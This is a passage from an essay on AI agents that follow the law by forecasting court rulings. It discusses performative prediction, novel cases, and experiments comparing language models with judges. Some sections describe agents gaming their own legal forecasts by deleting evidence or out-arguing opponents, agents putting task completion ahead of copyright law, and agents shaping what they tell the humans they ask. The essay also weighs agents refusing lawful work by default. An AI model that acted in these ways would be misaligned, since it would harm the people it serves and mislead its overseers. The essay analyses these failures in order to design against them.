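How much this matters depends on the weight judges give the forecast. In a simple example, judges' own views would at first lead them to condemn an act 60 per cent of the time, this figure then falls to 40 per cent, and developers retrain the model each year on the latest rulings. If judges weigh the forecast and their own view equally, the rate of condemnation falls to 50 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent in the second. If they give the forecast nine times as much weight as their own view, the rate does not drop below 50 per cent until the seventh year. If they simply follow the forecast, it stays at 60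 per cent permanently.

Studies so far suggest that algorithmic advice does not easily sway judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised trial in real courts, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but the tool made no significant difference to their rate of mistakes about reoffending. Other studies report that judges often override the advice, and one found that its influence decreased over time.

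These results are reassuring, but they may not carry over to forecasts of rulings. A risk score gives the judge information about the defendant, and she may feel that she knows the defendant better. A forecast of how the court of appeal would rule is about judges who can bind and reverse her. Most of the tools in the review also use simple statistical formulas, and none can explain a recommendation in fluent legal prose. Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, calls the effect of judges' use of AI on legal outcomes in civil disputes "underexplored".

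Judges are already using language models. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, though only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to receive or not receive JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's statutes and rulings. The judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and their later opinions contained more text that a classifier attributed to AI. Courts with more exposure to the tool and its training resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But none of these measures would show whether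 the judges' rulings had become more alike.

A legal tool can affect a ruling without predicting it. Pauline McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, calls such systems "engines of influence", because a search result or a first draft affects which arguments a judge considers. If a research tool and a forecasting model were trained on the same old judgments, the tool could push judges towards the forecast even if they never saw it.

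### Training on the results

In *Performative Prediction*, machine learning researchers Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, Z for a case together with its outcome, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use model θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

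PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The best model in this sense is the one with the lowest performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model fits better the data that θ* produced:

E[ℓ(Z; θ*)] ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for every θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

When developers retrain a stable model, they compare it with alternatives only on new data that it helped to create. They get the same model back and are likely to think that it is correct, but a different model would have led to different rulings, and might have fitted those rulings better.

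Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the point with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Judges would resemble the coin if they became more confident when a forecast supported the way they already lean. Suppose they would condemn an act 60 per cent of the time on their own, and each ten points of forecast above 50 per cent adds two points to that rate. A forecast of 60 per cent raises the rate to 62. Developers retrain the model, it forecasts 62 per cent, and the rate rises to 62.4. With further retraining, the forecast and the rate both converge on 62.5 per cent. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but it overstates how often judges would have condemned the act without it.

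The model with the lowest performative risk is worse in this respect. It forecasts about a 66.7 per cent chance that judges will condemn the act, and they then do so 63.3 per cent of the time. The forecast is too high even for the rulings it influenced, but its average squared error is slightly smaller than the stable model's because it made the rulings more one-sided and so easier to predict. Developers who reward a forecaster only for its score could therefore be rewarding it for influencing judges.

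Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions repeated retraining leads to a stable model, and that this model is close to the best one. One condition is that a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Agents that share a threshold break this condition. In the phones example, raising the forecast from 49 to 51 per cent would stop all 1,000 acts. Retraining would then leave the model unchanged, because there would be no new rulings.

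Later work gives more reasons not to rely on stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a simple case in which the usual retraining methods settle on the model with the highest performative risk, and calls stability a "vacuous guarantee" of performance in such settings. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can change outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the real outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some methods for reaching stability may favour models that make the data less varied, which could increase bias. In a court system, less varied data could mean that judges had stopped disagreeing.

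To measure a forecaster's influence, developers need rulings from judges who have not seen its forecasts. The Pakistani trial suggests this is possible, since a national judiciary let researchers randomly choose which judges received an AI tool. Researchers could similarly withhold forecasts from some judges and compare their rulings with those of judges who saw the forecasts. The comparison would not include cases that agents or settling parties had kept out of court.

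### An agent that can change the ruling

An agent might also influence a ruling deliberately. Suppose it will go ahead with a plan only if the chance that a court will condemn it is below 50 per cent, and it puts that chance at 60 per cent. It then works out that writing a better brief than its opponent could afford would reduce the chance to 45 per cent, and that deleting some messages as well would reduce it to 15 per cent. If the agent uses either of the lower figures, it will go ahead, although the plan is no more lawful than before. A more capable agent could treat more acts as lawful in this way.

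The remedy is to make the agent hold its own influence fixed when it forecasts. It should estimate

P(court condemns the act | the act, m₀)

where m₀ is a standard course of conduct after the act that is the same for every plan. Under m₀, the agent preserves the evidence, puts no pressure on anyone, and faces an opponent who argues as well as it does. The agent may not replace m₀ with whatever conduct would give the lowest probability. O'Keefe's earlier proposals already contain most of these conditions.

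Persuasion is harder to deal with than deleted messages, because arguing a case is lawful and a good argument may show that the act really was lawful. The forecast should therefore account for both the argument and the best reply to it. It must leave out any advantage that comes from facing a weaker opponent.

Researchers have tested how much this advantage matters when the decision-maker is an AI. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which language models decide cases using arguments from advocates who are typically more or less convincing. If the decision changes with the advocate, the model is responding to the advocacy as well as to the law and the facts. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that in an experiment with real appeal cases, some of them from Ireland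 and from England and Wales, leading models were "significantly influenced" by the quality of the arguments. An agent may therefore find it easier to persuade its forecaster than a court. Developers could run the same test on the forecaster by giving it strong and weak accounts of the same plan and checking that its probability estimate hardly changes.

The rule also has to cover other copies of the agent. One lender's agent that disables a phone has little effect on the law, but if a million agents do it, the practice may come to seem normal. Courts often consider common practice when they decide whether conduct was reasonable. An agent that counted on that effect would be treating an act as lawful because so many agents were about to do it.

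### Would enough cases still reach the courts?

Some people will still act without asking an agent and end up in court, but they may be too few to keep the forecasts up to date. If agents took over 95 per cent of the 1,000 acts and refrained from all of them, people would still perform 50, which would produce one ruling a year. Courts would then take 20 years to produce as many rulings as they used to produce in one. The remaining cases would also be unusual. A lender who disables a phone by hand after an agent has refused is probably less careful than most, so judges would see the worst examples and condemn a larger share of them, which would seem to confirm the old forecast.

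People can also arrange a test case. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879 but hardly ever enforced the ban, and in 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to it largely for that reason. Later that year Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton opened a birth control clinic in New Haven to get arrested. A court fined them $100 each, and in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Somebody had to break the law to get that ruling, and a law-following agent would have refused to help run the clinic. In *Brown*, the families could challenge segregation without committing a crime, so an agent could have helped them even if it expected them to lose. Designers should therefore make sure a forecast of defeat never stops an agent from helping someone bring a lawful claim.

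Test cases can also backfire. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) began when a citizens' committee in New Orleans arranged for Homer Plessy to be arrested in a whites-only railway carriage. The committee lost, and the ruling's "separate but equal" doctrine stood for 58 years, until *Brown* rejected it.

Legislatures can replace an outdated rule with a clear one without waiting for a case, but court rulings often prompt them to act. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over years of unequal pay, and Congress changed the law in January 2009. When agents quietly refrain from something, no losing plaintiff draws attention to the problem. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing how often their agents refuse each kind of act and how old the rulings behind those refusals are.

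Stiglitz proposes that courts limit the information forecasters receive, for example by waiting longer to announce which judges will hear a case. American appeals courts already differ in when they do this. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, announces the judges about two months before argument, partly because it hoped that some parties would then settle. Others wait until the morning of the argument. Courts could also issue unsigned opinions or not publish dissents, as the EU's Court of Justice does, although Stiglitz acknowledges that this would be a dramatic step in the United States. It would also make biased judges harder to identify, as the French ban on profiling judges does.

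Withholding information should lead to more trials between people who disagree, but it could also make cautious agents refrain more often. Suppose good data would let a forecaster split a group of acts into two halves, one with a 5 per cent risk of illegality and the other with a 45 per cent risk. An agent that refuses any act with a risk above 20 per cent would perform the safer half. If the courts withheld that data, the forecaster would give every act a 25 per cent risk, and the agent would refuse them all.

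## What can a forecast say about cases no court has decided?

Courts cannot currently find that an AI agent broke the law, because legal duties bind persons and an AI agent is not a legal person. If a lender's agent disabled a borrower's phone, a court could hold that the lender broke the law, but not that the agent did. A perfect forecaster would therefore always assign zero probability to a court finding that an agent itself had broken the law, even if the agent was planning to poison someone.

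*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) calls this the Law-Grounding Problem and compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that animals can act but cannot violate the law, which is why the old practice of putting them on trial now seems strange.

The agent could instead ask whether a court would hold its principal liable, but the principal may not be liable either. Many wrongs require knowledge or intent, and a principal who delegates a task may have neither. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit, but only if the employee has breached a legal duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties.

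### Pretending that a human did it

The usual solution is to ask what a court would hold if a human had done the same thing. *Law-Following AI 1* defined a law-following AI as one that assumes the law applies to it as it would to a human. Kolt and colleagues likewise want an AI to respect copyright when it builds a website, whether or not copyright law binds the AI. Lawmakers have taken the same approach. Kolt points to recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI, which refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

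O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach and sees advantages in it. It requires no change in the law, and it is probably what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed a copyright. Similarly, lawyers can call the King of England's acts lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution. The approach also suits a forecaster, since nearly all the rulings it can learn from are about people and companies.

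Forecasting works less well when liability depends on a state of mind. American prison officials violate the Eighth Amendment if they know of a serious risk to a prisoner's health and disregard it. Suppose an AI agent running a prison pharmacy cancels a prisoner's medicine, months after receiving a message that he would go blind without it. A human official who had honestly forgotten the message might not be liable. The agent still had the message in storage but did not retrieve it when cancelling the doses, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowing or forgetting. O'Keefe adds that agents may be able to erase their own memories, which no human official can do.

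Negligence raises a different difficulty, because courts compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. A pharmacist who misses a warning about two drugs in last week's medical journals has probably not been negligent, since nobody can read them all, but an AI agent could have read them all overnight. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the imaginary human in the agent's place had read them too. The forecast mostly depends on that choice, because a court would probably excuse a pharmacist who had not seen the warning and find negligent one who had seen it and dispensed the drugs anyway.

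Some acts by AI agents have no human equivalent. O'Keefe expects that agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once, and reason almost perfectly about what their copies are thinking. Suppose two rival petrol stations use copies of one model to set their prices. Each copy works out what the other will charge, and both settle on a high price without exchanging a message. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally lets each of them match the other independently, so two humans who did this would probably be acting lawfully. But human rivals can rarely keep prices high for long by guessing what the other will do, which is one reason that allowing it does little harm. A court might extend the definition of an agreement to cover the copies, or treat them as a single actor, and it is hard to predict which from rulings about humans.

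The repair also fails for laws written only for AI. If a legislature required every AI agent to keep a readable log of its reasoning, no human could violate the rule, and the forecast would be zero again.

O'Keefe therefore prefers, at least in some cases, that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them any rights. Courts could then work out what counts as knowledge in an AI, or when several copies are one actor. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds duties without personhood coherent as legal doctrine but doubts that engineers can build agents that reliably obey them. Under such a law, a forecaster could ask what the AI's own duties are instead of pretending that the AI is a person. But for years there would be few rulings on those duties, so the forecaster would still have to learn from cases about people. The comparison with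 people is good enough when an agent disables a phone or signs a contract, but it gets worse as the agent's conduct becomes less like anything a person could do.

### New facts, unclear words and missing rules

Even when a human is the one acting, a case can be new in several ways, and how much to trust a forecast depends on which way it is new.

Some undecided cases involve new facts but settled law. Suppose a lender tells its AI agent to clone the voice of a borrower's daughter and use it to trick him into paying. Perhaps no court has ruled on a cloned voice, but deceiving someone to get their money is fraud whatever the medium, so the forecast that a court would find fraud should be close to certain. A weak model might still put its estimate too close to the average because the technology is unfamiliar.

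Sometimes a rule exists but its words do not settle the case. Hart called this open texture. O'Keefe's 2022 post cites cases in which courts had to apply older legal concepts to computers. American copyright law says that a copy must be "fixed", and in 1993 a federal appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's temporary memory makes a fixed copy. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee who had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its workers. It claimed trespass to chattels, an old wrong that covers meddling with another person's belongings. California's highest court rejected the claim by four votes to three, because the emails had not damaged the computers or stopped them working. A forecaster in either case could have found older rulings that resembled the new dispute in some respects but not others, and its probability would have depended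 on which resemblances it weighted most.

There may also be no rule yet. In 1902 Abigail Roberson asked New York's highest court to stop a flour company from using her portrait in its advertisements without her consent. The court refused, by four votes to three, because it found no right of privacy in the law. Three years later Georgia's highest court considered a similar complaint, about a man's photograph in an insurance advertisement, and unanimously recognised the right. A model trained on all earlier rulings would have had one recent decision by a respected court to rely on, and would probably have predicted that the Georgia court would reject the claim.

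A forecasting model returns a number in all of these situations, and the number need not look any different. Good calibration on past cases does not solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 acts a 10 per cent chance of being unlawful. Of these, 950 are of a familiar type, and 8 per cent of them are unlawful. The other 50 raise new questions, and 48 per cent of them are unlawful. The total is

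950 × 0.08 + 50 × 0.48 = 76 + 24 = 100

or exactly 10 per cent. The developers would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated, yet nearly half of the new acts it treats as fairly safe would be illegal. They could only discover this by scoring the new questions separately, and few of those ever produce a ruling.

A forecast may be unreliable if it changes when somebody rewords the question. Kolt cites 2025 work by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, which concluded that language models' readings of legal texts were unstable and matched human judgments poorly. Newer models may be more stable, but an agent could still check with little effort by describing the same act in ten equally accurate ways and treating a wide spread of answers as a sign that its forecast is unreliable. A narrow spread would be less informative, because the model could be making the same mistake each time.

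### Training AI on copyrighted work

The lawsuits over AI training show what an agent could have learned from a forecaster while the law was still unsettled. American copyright law permits "fair use" of protected work. The statute requires judges to weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, but Congress wrote it in 1976, and its text does not settle whether a company may train an AI model on other people's books.

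In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers within days of each other. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, found the training highly transformative. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because a model can flood a market with competing work in a way that no schoolchild could. He said that training on protected work without permission would often be illegal, but he ruled for Meta because the authors who sued it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market.

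A forecaster could have correctly predicted the results in both the Meta and Anthropic cases. But an agent that took the Meta forecast to mean that training was lawful would have misread it, because Chhabria was ruling on the evidence the plaintiffs in that case had produced. The Anthropic forecast also depended on how the agent described its plan, because Alsup held that buying and scanning books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

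The case against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, was even harder to predict. Thomson Reuters had refused to license material from its legal database, Westlaw, to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor. The memos contained legal questions that the contractor's lawyers had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS used the memos to train a search engine that answered users' questions with passages from court opinions.

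In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute to a jury. While preparing for the trial, he reread the material and decided he had been wrong. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, rejected the fair use defence and found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. He had previously thought that a headnote's originality depended on how far its wording differed from the judgment's. He now compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates something original by choosing which marble to cut away. Neither the statute nor the dispute had changed, so a forecaster with complete access to Bibas's opinions in 2023 would have wrongly predicted his 2025 decision.

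ROSS appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, and the signs before its ruling conflicted. According to a transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026), ROSS's lawyer told the judges that their court's unanimous decision in another copyright case that April required them to reverse Bibas. Lawyers who followed the hearing drew the opposite conclusion. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reported "meaningful skepticism" that a system with the same function as the original could be fair use. ROSS lost in September 2026. As with Supreme Court cases, the useful evidence came from the oral argument. The argument took place six years after the lawsuit began, far too late for an agent deciding whether to copy the headnotes.

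The ruling also shows that a forecaster may learn little from an outcome without the court's reasons. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court had at first sealed its reasoning. Until the opinion became public, a forecaster could learn that ROSS had lost but not why. The opinion was narrow. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which ROSS had used a rival's material for a very similar purpose. She noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, the kind that creates new text or images. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test almost immediately how far her reasoning extends.

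Suppose an agent now has to forecast whether a court would condemn training a generative model on purchased books. With so few rulings, a simple forecaster might use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Neither California judge condemned the training itself, so counting only those two cases gives

(0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25 per cent

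If the forecaster also counts ROSS, the result is

(1 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 40 per cent

An agent with a 30 per cent threshold would go ahead on the first figure and refuse on the second. Which figure it should use depends on whether the difference between a search engine and a generative model matters to fair use, which is the legal question that forecasting was supposed to let the agent avoid. A language model weighs the cases more subtly than this formula does, but it still has to weigh them. The 25 per cent figure is also very rough. On the formula's own assumptions, a 90 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 63 per cent.

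### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a second dispute, two federal courts reached opposite results within two months. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the litigation. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld, two to one, a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

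If a defence contractor's agent had asked in July whether a court would strike down "the designation", a forecaster could have answered either yes or no and pointed to a ruling that proved it right. The agent needed to ask about each statute and each court separately, then combine the answers. If the contractor could use Claude only if both designations were struck down, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being struck down, the chance that the contractor could use Claude was 25 per cent. If one argument was bound to decide both cases, the chance was 50 per cent. After the August ruling, an agent that made the second assumption would have been wrongly certain that the other designation would be struck down too.

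The contractor's agent could safely obey both designations until a court set them aside. An agent helping Pentagon officials draft them would have been in a harder position. Whether an official act is unlawful retaliation depends largely on the officials' motives, which they might not have told the agent. There were also few earlier rulings on designations of American companies to help a forecaster predict how judges would balance free speech against military security.

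### What to do when the forecast is not good enough

An agent that recognises a legal question no court has decided can stop and ask a person, decline to act by default, have its principal seek a ruling in advance, or reason by analogy from decided cases. A reader of O'Keefe's 2022 post tested these options with the extreme example of copying a person's mind into a computer.

The reader imagined several ways in which a law-following AI might classify the uploading procedure. It might treat uploading as murder and refuse. It might treat it as medicine and spend years qualifying as a doctor first, even though it had invented the procedure itself. It might find no law on the subject and upload people without restriction. Or it might regard itself as equipment and look for a doctor willing to start the procedure. Each answer is an analogy, and a forecaster's probability of illegality would vary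 greatly with the analogy it adopted. The reader wanted humans to make such a decision after serious thought, rather than have it depend on the wording of an old statute.

O'Keefe replied that his design would produce roughly that result. The AI would tell its principal that the procedure might be murder and that it could not proceed until somebody had clarified the law. The principal could then try to change the law, or ask a court for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal position without ordering anyone to do anything. The reader objected that an AI that wanted to upload a patient with cancer could mention uploading but not the drug that would also cure them, and the patient would then press for the law to change. The reader also did not want an AI to hide a good idea because of a legal technicality. Asking people has a weakness, since the agent chooses what to tell them.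 The rule that an agent may not count on its own influence over a court should therefore also cover its influence over whoever answers its questions.

Asking a lawyer is also worth less on a new question than on an old one, because often nobody knows the answer to a new question until a court decides it. Suppose an agent refuses to act when the risk that an act is unlawful exceeds 20 per cent, and it puts the risk at 40 per cent. If refusing would cost its principal $100,000 when the act was lawful, the expected loss from refusing is 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000. A ruling that settled the matter would be worth up to that much. Legal advice that only lowered the estimate to 30 per cent would be worth nothing, because the agent would still refuse.

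Courts, however, are slow and do not answer every question. American federal courts give declaratory judgments only where parties have an actual dispute, so they would not rule on a procedure that nobody could yet perform. Litigation can also outlast those who need the answer. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS shut down in 2021 because of the cost, more than five years before the appeal ended. Agencies can be quicker. The US tax authority, for example, will tell a taxpayer in a private letter ruling how it would treat a planned transaction. Designers could ask regulators to offer similar rulings for AI agents, which would suit questions that arise thousands of times.

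Refraining by default is suitable for mind uploading when the person is healthy, but when the person is dying, refraining is also a decision with irreversible results. If agents applied the default to every new question, they would also block much lawful innovation. When Universal sued Sony in 1976 over its home video recorder, nobody knew whether taping a television programme was fair use. An appeals court held that it was not, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it was. Agents following this default would have kept the recorders off the market and, as with other acts that agents avoid, no case would have arisen to show that they were wrong.

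The remaining option is to reason by analogy, as judges do with new cases. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the same with a store of earlier decisions, or use the standard maxims that lawyers apply to unclear texts. This gives the agent an answer when no one is available to ask, and reasons that a person can check. But Alsup and Chhabria, judges in the same courthouse, disagreed about whether an AI model is like a schoolchild. To choose between their analogies, an agent needs a view about what copyright is for, and it is then interpreting the law itself rather than forecasting. A sensible design would use analogy to narrow the possibilities and leave the final choice to a person whenever the act could do serious and lasting harm.

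### The realist reply

A legal realist would say that judges' sense of good policy influences their rulings even in settled areas of law, and still guides them when no precedent settles the case. A forecaster that knows what judges tend to care about should therefore predict better than chance even on a question no court has answered.

The ROSS case offers some support. Apart from the arguments about AI, it involved a company that asked for a rival's material, was refused, and got it through a contractor in order to win the rival's customers. Judges have disliked that kind of conduct since long before computers existed. The appeals court described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case, which suggests that it saw the matter the same way.

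The other rulings show the limits of the reply. Bibas had the same facts in 2023 and was not yet ready to rule for Thomson Reuters. Alsup and Chhabria reached the same result although they disagreed widely on policy. The appeals judges in the Anthropic case had the same briefs and split two to one, so a forecaster would have needed to know how each of them weighed military security against free speech. A forecast based on such information depends more on which judges are sitting than a forecast in a settled area does, which was Dorf's complaint about lower courts that predict votes. An agent acting for the state has the most reason to avoid such forecasts, but it would have little else to rely on for new questions.

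Developers could measure how much policy instinct helps by training a forecaster only on rulings from before a technology existed, such as the photocopier or the video recorder, then testing it on the first rulings about that technology. Current general-purpose models were trained on those rulings, so developers would have to build a model from old texts or collect first rulings as courts issue them. The generative AI cases now before American courts would be a good place to start.

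## Would an AI do better to reason about the law itself?

The main rival to forecasting is first-order legal reasoning, in which the AI acts on its own conclusion about what the law requires. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a version for treaties, in which an agent compares its plan with a treaty's text before acting and refuses to proceed if it concludes that the plan would break the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a language model does not weigh legal risk as a judge does, but only predicts which words come next. That describes the mechanism fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the model's legal conclusions are good, which researchers can test.

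### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. It came from the appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes in Bosnia. The main question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

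Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, and gave others a precedent that did require it. They also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. One regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. This difference had little or no bearing on whether the defendant had aided the crimes.

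The judges upheld the conviction 93 per cent of the time when the defendant was unrepentant, but only 56 per cent of the time when the defendant was remorseful. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, and it upheld the conviction in 84 per cent of runs with the unrepentant defendant and 90 per cent with the remorseful one, a difference that could easily be chance. Precedent did affect GPT-4o, which upheld the conviction in 98 per cent of runs when the precedent supported it and 76 per cent when it did not. The judges upheld the conviction less often when the precedent supported it (65 per cent) than when it did not (86 per cent). GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time.

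GPT-4o therefore followed the law more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent counted against. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could properly decline to follow it. The longest documents exceeded GPT-4o's input limit, so it worked from summaries, which may have removed hints about the defendant's character. Some later models that read the full text were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was.

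Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students, who behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that the model was the worse judge, because few people would replace professional judges with students. But students may be better than judges at applying a precedent on paper, even if they lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness.

*Silicon Formalism*, a second study, supports the first with more striking results. In its test case, a passenger in a car crash suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Kansas capped damages of this kind at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"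 to the dispute, which the experiment treated as the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. The two studies are not independent because they share the same two authors, but the second covers a different area of law and uses a stronger model.

### Applying the law and forecasting judges

If judges depart from the law this often, a good model should uphold the remorseful defendant's conviction when asked to apply the precedent, even though it should also predict that only about ten of 25 federal judges would do so.

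When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o the second question, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The real shares ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, so the forecasts contained almost no information about the case. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o relied on the fact that appeal courts usually affirm. A designer therefore cannot count on a new prompt to turn a model that reasons about law into a forecaster. Training on real votes, as Stiglitz did for the Supreme Court, looks more promising.

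GPT-4o did separate the two questions in another test, which used a 1949 story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In the story, five judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. When asked how each judge would decide the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would fail to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

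Better models may not close the gap with human judges. Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points on average. The difference was about 60 points for Gemini 3 Pro, a later and stronger model.

An agent that gets two answers has to act on one of them, and the right choice depends on why the judges departed from the law. Most lawyers would call leniency towards a remorseful defendant a mistake on this question, and an idealized forecast would leave it out. It is harder to say whether the judges who avoided the Kansas cap made a mistake.

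### The trouble with the AI's own reading

*Silicon Formalism* reports a small example of the radically unorthodox conclusions that worried O'Keefe and colleagues. In every run, the older model GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where both people lived. This was wrong in the Wyoming runs, where the rule plainly required the law of the place of the accident. Ten of the 13 human judges who received a Wyoming version got it right. A widely used model would repeat the mistake in every such case until somebody noticed.

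Stronger models avoided that mistake, so plain errors are becoming less of a worry. But a model can still give the same answer every time to a question on which judges may properly differ. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard requires the law of the shared home state, because it lets a court weigh several connections and even ask which state has the better law. Judges who avoided the cap may have been using that discretion to get a badly injured woman full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. GPT-5 applied the cap every time, in effect treating an open standard as a fixed rule and leaving no room for the judges' moral objection.

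GPT-4o leaned the other way, wrongly rejecting the cap in 21 runs. In seven of those, its reasoning mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap, and in one of the seven it added that this fitted the idea of compensating the victim. The standard's loose wording had let in moral judgment, much as Dworkin would have predicted.

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, similarly found that models' readings of the US Constitution were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. They conclude that anyone who uses a model to interpret the Constitution faces much the same theoretical choices as a human interpreter. One such choice is whether to follow a statute's wording or its purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings of the 2025 workshop that designers would have to make this choice explicitly and be comfortable with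 agents applying it automatically on a large scale.

An AI may also fail to notice that a legal text leaves it a choice between readings. *Beyond Words* (Scher 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a federal appeals court in eight cases and found that they disagreed half the time about whether a legal text was ambiguous. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but missing an ambiguity matters because an agent that finds a text clear has no reason to ask anyone about it.

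Unlike an agent with a task to finish, the models in Posner and Saran's experiments also had nothing to gain from either answer. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) describes tests in which agents often put finishing a task ahead of obeying copyright law, and did so more when users pressed them. Designers could reduce this problem by having a separate model interpret the law without telling it which answer the principal wants.

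### Why a percentage is not enough

Forecasting has the opposite weakness, since it produces an answer with no argument behind it. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision would rest on patterns in legal texts, and so would lack the kind of rationale a valid judicial decision needs. Afrouzi's argument is about AI judges, but people may also want to contest an agent's decision to carry out or refuse an order.

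Suppose an insurer has to pay for the car crash. The victim has sued in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, and both people lived in Kansas. The insurer orders its AI agent to pay $250,000, the Kansas limit, and to withhold the other $500,000. In the experiment, 17 of the 23 judges who received this version of the case refused to apply the cap. If the forecaster uses their share as its estimate, it puts the chance that a court would find the full sum due at 74 per cent. An insurer given only this figure cannot tell whether to look for new evidence, argue about the legal standard or pay the full sum.

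The argument graphs discussed at the workshop would give it more to work with. A graph for the cap might have five steps:

1. The victim sued in South Dakota, so that state's rules choose the law.
2. Those rules select the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.
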